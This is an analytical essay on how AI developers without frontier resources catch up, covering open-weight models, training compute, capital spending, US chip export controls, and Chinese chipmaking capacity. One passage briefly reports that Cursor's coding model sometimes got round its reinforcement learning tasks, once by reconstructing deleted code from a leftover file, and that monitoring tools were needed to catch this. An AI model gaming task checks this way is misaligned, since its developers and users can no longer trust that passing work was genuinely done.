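A follower that loses access to closed models, or prefers not to depend on them, can download an open one. Someone else has already paid for the pretraining and the experiments behind it. But the download lacks several things the follower needs, and nobody has promised to keep publishing better models.

### What the weights allow

A follower with a model's weights can keep training the model, not just ask it for answers as an ordinary API customer does. Cursor, the American maker of programming tools, did this in 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued pretraining the model on a mixture of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining helped, its researchers tried three amounts of it on a smaller Qwen model, each followed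 by the same reinforcement learning. The better the model predicted code after pretraining, the higher its rewards were at the end of reinforcement learning.

Anyone with the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, which APIs normally hide. Cursor used these probabilities to correct mistakes in its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If the model called a tool that did not exist, the training software inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint changed the model's probabilities, and Cursor then trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This method corrects a single mistake in a session of hundreds of steps, which would barely affect a reward given for the whole session.

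Nobody can take back an open model that a follower has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can cut off users of its models and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Access to future open models is less certain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, wrote that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

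Many open models also come with a paper that explains the method, which helps even developers who don't use the weights. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released an open model called Inkling in July 2026. It trained Inkling from scratch, but the mixture-of-experts design largely follows the one DeepSeek published for V3.

### What the download leaves out

Most open models come without their training data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, distinguishes fully open models, whose makers release code, data and weights, from open-weight models, whose makers release only the weights. A follower with only the weights can't repeat the pretraining at a larger size.

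A follower also has to find its own reinforcement learning tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one type, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, the model had to rebuild it, and the program's tests checked the result. The model sometimes got round the task, once by working out part of the deleted code from a leftover file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch these workarounds.

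The last missing input is chips. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights fill about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a follower needs at least 13 of them to hold the model and many more to serve a large number of users. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), Cursor used K2.5 through another company, Fireworks AI, which hosts the model for training and serving.

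### How much compute a download saves

DeepSeek used far more computing power to train V3 than to develop R1 from it. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and all but 5,000 went on pretraining and on extending the length of text the model could handle, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* reports another 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for the experimental R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing examples and 41,000 for R1 itself.

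So a follower that downloaded V3's pretrained model and repeated those steps would need about a twentieth of the 2.93 million GPU-hours used for the whole job. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, that would cost $294,000 instead of about $5.9 million. Neither figure includes experiments, so the follower would also avoid the cost of the failed attempts made while developing V3.

The difference can be larger for a national project with a narrow aim. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports the chip-hours used for two models with 70 billion parameters. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch with about 6 million hours on H200 chips. A Singaporean project adapted Meta's Llama to Southeast Asian languages with about 76,000 hours on H200s and H100s, roughly an eightieth as much. The Swiss project, however, chose its model's training data itself.

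Downloading an open model saves much less if the follower does a lot of its own training. The table shows the share of each model's training compute that went into the base model, the part a download can replace. For the open model Olmo 3, whose developer did both the base training and the later training, the share is based on the 47 days of pretraining and the total cost in *Olmo 3* (2025). Cursor's figures come from Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), and from The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

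| Model | Share of training compute in the base model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, built on V3 | 95% |
| Olmo 3 | a little over 80% |
| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | about 25% |
| Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5 | 15% |

Robinson gave the 25% figure while users were criticising Cursor for not mentioning Kimi at Composer 2's launch, so he had a reason to make Moonshot's contribution sound small. It is still plausible that the contribution was small, since reinforcement learning now takes much more compute than it did for R1. Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, is training its next model from scratch with ten times the total compute. Kimi K2.5's pretraining would make up only 1.5% of that, and starting from K2.5 would tie the new model to K2.5's size.

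### How far this has taken them

According to The Decoder, Cursor's Composer 2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on programming benchmarks in May 2026. On one of them, Cursor's own, it cost less than a dollar per task, against up to $11 for its rivals. Composer is built only for programming, but Cursor had never pretrained a frontier model and still caught up in one valuable skill. It had a strong motive, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both its suppliers and its competitors, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out.

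Thinking Machines' Inkling took less from Chinese developers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Thinking Machines says it used the data only to start the later stages, and that this step took a small fraction of the compute and came before reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts. In the company's comparison, Inkling scored about the same as K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (29.7% against 29.4%), and better on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks (63.8% against 51.3%). GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released a month before Inkling, scored higher on both, with 40.1% and 82.7%.

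Chinese developers have borrowed from American open models too. DeepSeek trained six small models on R1's answers, building two from versions of Meta's Llama and four from Alibaba's Qwen. According to Luong, Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives by March 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

American companies also use Chinese open models while training little themselves. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. This figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own chips, but it also leaves out most Claude users, who don't go through OpenRouter.

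### Can a modest developer catch up without a download?

A developer that downloads no open models still gains as chips get cheaper and methods spread. Fogelson and colleagues use this to argue that a developer with a fixed budget will eventually match the frontier on some measures.

Their argument starts with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest shrinks as effective compute grows. Suppose two developers start level. One keeps the same budget, so its effective compute grows each year by a factor a, which comes from better chips and better methods. The other also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. After t years, the gap between them, as a share of the avoidable loss they started with, is:

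gap = a^(−αt) − b^(−αt)

α measures how quickly loss falls with compute. In the earlier paper that introduced the argument, Gundlach and colleagues set α at 0.155 and assumed that each year chips improve 1.4-fold, methods improve 2.8-fold and the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold. That makes a about 3.9 and b about 14. The second column of the table uses these rates. The third shows the case where the fixed-budget developer still gets cheaper chips but no longer gets better methods.

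| Years since the budgets diverged | Gap if everyone gets the new methods | Gap if the leader keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 58% |
| 20 | 1% | 35% |

The gap grows at first because the leader's extra spending buys a lot of improvement. It then shrinks because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The gap is widest after a little over three years if methods are shared. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the peak comes after nearly six years and the gap is still large after 20. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow modest developers substantially, but say the argument holds in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. They are correct, but on these numbers the long run is several decades.

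#### What the argument assumes

A follower generally converges with the leader only on a measure that has a limit, such as loss or a test score. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans at chess no longer gains from a bigger computer. The ratio between two models' error rates has no such limit. In Fogelson and colleagues' simplified model, an AI model's error rate is proportional to its avoidable loss once errors are rare. After 20 years with shared methods, the gap in loss is only 1%, but the fixed-budget model makes about 50 times as many errors as the frontier model.

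Capability indexes have the same problem. Fogelson and colleagues point to evidence that the underlying scale of such an index rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, a developer whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind on the index every year, even as its scores on many individual tests catch up.

Methods that work better at larger scale, such as the Transformer, raise b. This widens the gap for a time but doesn't change the long-run result. The equation describes a developer whose budget never grows, and the developer in Gundlach and colleagues' example has just $1,000. DeepSeek and Moonshot spend more each year, so they should stay closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

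The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had converged remarkably with the best ones. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they called those data inconclusive.

Open models could explain part of this difference, because someone who downloads a model pays only to run it. Based on falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a small developer can soon afford to run the largest model in existence, but only if the model's maker publishes the weights.

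### Who keeps publishing

A developer with enough chips to run an open model can always do at least as well as that model, and in early 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But competing followers can all use the same open models, so none of them gains an advantage over the others. This minimum rises only when someone with a lot of compute publishes a better model. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and takes a year to develop its next model, everyone who builds on its Kimi models will have to wait as well.

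Since 2025, some companies have moved toward open models and others away from them. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, several other Chinese developers released open models too. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened ERNIE 4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, after training it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips.

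In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta's next generation of models would be closed. The company apparently still planned to offer open versions "eventually". Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most widely adapted, was leaning towards closed releases.

Developers' need for money is one reason to expect more of this. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, partly covered by state investment funds and subsidised computing, and have now begun trying to earn money from their models. The committees want American companies to stop relying on these models, so they have an interest in presenting the models as an unreliable supply. But the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai show similar losses. On the other hand, Luong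 says that developers have a reason to keep publishing, because they learn from what people do when many adapt their models.

Political pressure could also cut American followers off from the best open models. Cursor told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal information systems and from work on federal contracts.

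As a replacement, they propose a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. American developers of open models would have permission to use the kind of help that the committees accuse Chinese companies of stealing.

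## Can money buy the chips a follower cannot make?

An open model can bring a follower close to the frontier in one skill, but pretraining its own frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Buying or renting them requires money, and it also requires the US government's permission, because nearly all of the best chips contain American technology.

### What each side invests

The table shows capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres) from July to September 2026. The American figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Tencent's figure is from City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, converted from yuan at the rate Alibaba used. Alibaba's is from Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

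| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $50 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion |

The four American companies invested $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier and more than ten times what the two Chinese companies invested. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The comparison leaves out ByteDance because it is a private company. Some of the spending on both sides is not for AI.

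Chinese spending is rising quickly too. Tencent invested more in that one quarter than in all of 2025, and Alibaba's spending rose 60% in a year. Yet in late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected the big Chinese cloud companies' investment to stay roughly flat until 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited this forecast and attributed it mainly to the companies' lack of access to chips. The extra money may not have bought many more chips, though. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher component prices, and Tencent paid for much of its computing power in advance.

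American and Chinese companies are both straining to pay for infrastructure. In the first nine months of 2026 the four American companies invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had invested less than two-thirds of their operating cash. Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their third-quarter revenue into infrastructure, but Google buys more because its revenue is about four times as large.

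Alibaba is the clearest case of a company that has money and lacks chips. It launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for computing, then announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). In November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that cloud growth might slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%, and that the 20-gigawatt plan might shrink until Alibaba's own chips were ready (Sean, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*).

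Smaller Chinese developers are less able to raise money. City News Service reports that shares in MiniMax and Z.ai have fallen to about a tenth of their peak, so selling new shares would now raise far less than at the peak.

### How customers and lenders pay for chips

A developer can spend its revenue on chips, then use them to train a better model and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.82 for every dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research, so its revenue could in principle pay for its next chips. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax took in 29 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, too little to pay for its next chips.

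The loop has a delay, because developers often have to order capacity before they know how much demand they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much wipes out the profit, and buying too little drives customers to competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

A developer can also borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. Outside investors have since committed almost that much in loans.

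About $34.5 billion of the money pays for TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic agreed to lease for five years. A company created only for this deal borrows the money, then buys and owns the chips, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, can take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips. It also covers most of what the lenders are still owed, under a guarantee that applies to $30 billion of the debt. Google similarly guarantees the rent for five data centres, whose builders have borrowed another $15.2 billion.

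Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. The guarantee is worth at most that much, because part of the difference reflects the guaranteed lenders' right to be repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' compute. Its evidence is one company whose revenue then grew more than fivefold in about five months, and lenders could become warier after a bad year. The Information says instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It made that claim while introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out chips and must borrow or raise heavily to buy them. Capital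 could easily be scarce for those companies but plentiful for Anthropic, which is backed by Google and Broadcom.

Rich American followers can do the same as Anthropic. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua, and SpaceX, which owns xAI's successor, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027. A Chinese developer could hardly get such a guarantee for American chips, because the guarantee depends on a supplier that is allowed to sell them.

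### What Washington has let China buy

The US government began restricting AI chips in October 2022, when it stopped sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The limits relied heavily on the speed of the connections between chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls this a mistake, because manufacturers could easily get round it. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

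In October 2023 the government closed that gap and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. Since then the policy has changed direction several times:

- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
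- **April 2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. It later allowed them again, but the Chinese government then blocked imports.
- **December 2025.** The administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.
- **January 2026.** BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, put the decision into effect by moving such chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

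Under the January rule, a seller has to certify that there are enough chips for American buyers, have an independent laboratory test every shipment, and list remote users from China and several other countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and the text of the BIS rule.

Chinese companies also needed Beijing's approval to buy H200s, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Graylin infers from remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Nvidia had sold none to China by spring 2026.

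McGuire believes Beijing refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, it worked, since Washington then offered the H200. But this explanation fits the H200 less well, unless Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The other possibility is that the Chinese government was willing to slow its AI developers to protect its chipmakers.

### The rule on renting

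Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service that export controls did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS says the rule in force since 19 November aims to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

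Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The limit applies in every country, and data centres that operate as one system are counted as one.

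A company limited to 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a model released in 2024. Without a licence for more, it could run small experiments and modest models but could not train anything close to the frontier.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how officials expect to enforce this. If a data centre withholds information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence, even if it bought its chips long before. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's suggestions, are exempt. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

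The rule could face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Renting, stockpiles and smuggling

Nobody has published a good total for the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad, but one deal suggests the scale. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times. At $3 per chip per hour, $150 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year, nearly eight times the new limit even if each Blackwell chip counted as only one H100.

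The previous limit was much looser. Shortly before the rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese customers could have used up to 49,000. Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe, but the limit of 750 applies there too.

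Some Chinese companies may have owned advanced chips abroad, although US law already required a licence for this. Quartz (2026) reports that questions arose in May about whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips after Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS responded in guidance that the licence requirement had applied since 2023.

Stockpiled chips can remain useful long after sales stop. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on H800s, which Nvidia had been unable to sell to China since late 2023. Huawei had a reserve of nearly three million processor dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 in breach of export controls, according to McGuire. But a company that relies on a stockpile falls behind as its rivals add chips. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year, a company that starts with a tenth as much and gets no new chips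 will have a fiftieth as much a year later.

The largest figure for smuggling comes from an American case in which intermediaries allegedly sent China $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, that is 40,000 to 67,000 chips. This would be a big addition for one Chinese developer, but only 2% to 4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Total smuggling is presumably higher, since the case covers only what investigators allege.

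### What three million H200s would have meant

McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia makes.

The arithmetic is correct. In McGuire's more generous scenario, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs 60% as well as an H100, whose performance is similar to the H200's. At that rate, Huawei's 2027 output would equal 2.4 million H200s, fewer than three million. The true figure is probably lower, because the chip Huawei plans to make that year has less processing power than the 910C.

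However, this comparison of single years makes the gap look wider. In the same scenario, Huawei's total output from 2025 to 2027 is equivalent to about four million H200s, so China would have made the equivalent of three million by some time in 2027. In McGuire's middle scenario, with half the output, China would take until 2028 to reach that total.

McGuire favours keeping the controls and assumes that Chinese companies would buy everything on offer, but it is doubtful that they could have paid for it. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of data centres. At that ratio, three million H200s would need more than three gigawatts, which would cost about $170 billion at Huang's upper figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. H200s are older and cheaper, but even half of that would exceed what Alibaba and Tencent together would invest in a year at their autumn rate. Alibaba pledged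 a little over $53 billion across three years, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*. ByteDance and Baidu would have shared the cost, and more chips might have attracted more lenders. Still, with unrestricted sales on this scale, money would soon have become the limiting input for some Chinese companies.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will eventually replace American suppliers. Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, says the controls have clearly sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, though these remain one or two generations behind the best Western chips. Chinese developers have begun adapting their models to domestic chips and have trained some models on them. Graylin expects the United States to lose its leverage as the two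 industries separate.

Events since then offer some support. Alibaba's chip unit announced a new AI processor in September 2026 and has filed for a stock market listing. After the November rule, Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to The Business Times. Companies that can get Nvidia chips have little reason to go to the trouble of switching, so restrictions probably bring Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have.

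Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the restrictions, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The executive's company would benefit from imports, though so would most people who know enough to judge their effect.

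Graylin's other evidence is weaker. According to the essay, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the controls tightened, but most careful estimates for 2026 put it at four to eight months. The gap also depends on copying, published methods and distillation, so a narrower gap doesn't show that the controls failed to reduce China's computing power.

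Both sides can be right over different periods. Restrictions reduce Chinese developers' access to chips immediately, while new factories take years to build. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written about the 2023 rules, described the policy as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side even as China tried to replace American technology. The policy's success depends on how quickly Chinese chipmaking improves.

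### Followers who are free to buy

European developers can lag even when they are allowed to buy American chips. Katten notes that data centres in Europe can still buy them for ordinary customers. Mistral has always had that freedom, yet in May 2025 it was about as far behind the frontier as DeepSeek was a year later.

Money is a likely reason. At Huang's price and OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents, a number of chips OpenAI passed at the end of 2023, would cost up to $5.6 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of staying at the frontier grows 2- to 3.5-fold each year. They conclude that most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace, and recommend that smaller countries pool their resources and concentrate on running models themselves.

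The Gulf states can afford advanced chips but need American permission to buy them. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips Washington planned to sell the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year. The November 2026 rule requires licences for the Emirates, with an exception for deals between preapproved organisations (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, so the Gulf's money and chips have not been enough. A developer also needs people who know how to use the chips, as Meta found with Llama 4.

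Governments can also require permission for access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

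## How far is China from making its own AI chips?

Chinese developers who can't buy or rent enough American chips need Chinese-made ones. Huawei, the telecoms company, is China's largest designer of AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Its latest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei also produces far fewer chips than Nvidia.

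### Printing the circuits

Factories make chips on round silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. For each layer of the circuit, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer. After dozens of layers, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, rectangles of silicon that each hold a complete circuit. Finer lines fit more transistors on a die, and smaller transistors use less energy.

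Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which cost about $250 million each and have more than 100,000 parts, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). The Netherlands has restricted their export since 2019, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength.

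SMIC makes up for this by building each fine pattern in several steps. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and worked out one of these sequences of steps. A DUV machine appears to print guide lines 128 nanometres apart. Other machines coat the sides of each line and remove the line itself, leaving two lines in its place. Repeating this leaves four lines for each original one, 32 nanometres apart.

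Such methods let SMIC's newest process, N+3, pack transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. The extra steps add cost and make the process harder to control. In its 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips at 224 million. It expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

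### Yield

Every wafer has some defects, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies without any, is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so this example assumes 0.2. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and at that density 26% of dies that size would work. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 45% of those would work.

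Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer holds about 106 of the larger dies, of which 28 work, or 177 of the smaller ones, of which 79 work. The smaller design therefore gets 1.7 times as much working silicon from the same wafer, which Epoch AI thinks is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Because of its smaller dies, the 950 does less arithmetic than its predecessor, which McGuire took as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling.

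SMIC's yields are uncertain. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields of less than 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC, though yields depend on the design. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for data centre AI chips because their yields would be too low. But TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argues that smaller dies, joined in one package, could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. Both can be right, because under the formula yield falls exponentially as a die gets bigger. The formula is also somewhat pessimistic, because chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

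### Stacked memory and packaging

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has eight or more dies joined by vertical electrical connections, and a fault in any layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 95% chance of being fault-free, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

In the last stage, packaging, the factory mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires. China is a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But advanced AI chips are harder to package than ordinary ones, and one failure wastes every good die in the package.

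China is weakest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of 2026, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report published in The Standard that October. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation.

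CXMT has plenty of money. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Most of that came from ordinary memory, which has become scarce and had gross margins of about 85% in the first half of the year. CXMT gives up some of that profit on every wafer it moves to HBM, and for now most of the HBM on each wafer will be unusable. So it may be in CXMT's commercial interest to expand HBM production more slowly than Huawei or Beijing would like.

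### Processors or memory?

American and Taiwanese analysts disagree about whether processors or memory limit China's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei made 1.5 million chips in 2026, each with two 400-square-millimetre dies, it would need about 3,200 wafers a month at a 45% yield, or 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. At a 10% yield it would need less than a quarter of that capacity.

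Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure covers the whole company, which also makes many older kinds of chip, so it is weak evidence of how full the advanced lines are.

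Both shortages are probably real, but for different companies. Huawei is one of SMIC's most important customers and can expect a large share of its output, so memory limits Huawei first. Smaller designers may have trouble getting either memory or manufacturing capacity. Cambricon, one of these smaller designers, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and James treats that target as a test of how many AI chips SMIC can produce.

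### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, then calculates how many chips that memory could supply.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
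| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls stopped the sales at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that Huawei will use up its share in 2026.

The smuggling figures are much less reliable. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung products of selling restricted memory to China. Epoch AI counted any unusual rise in the two companies' revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

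The two versions of the 950 have the same processor dies but suit different stages of answering a user. Reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic, so the 950PR can do it with ordinary memory. To write the answer, the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token, so the 950DT gets the scarce HBM.

Huawei's total for the year is 1.5 million chips, which Epoch AI converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that are much faster, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. Huawei's output is also about half of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

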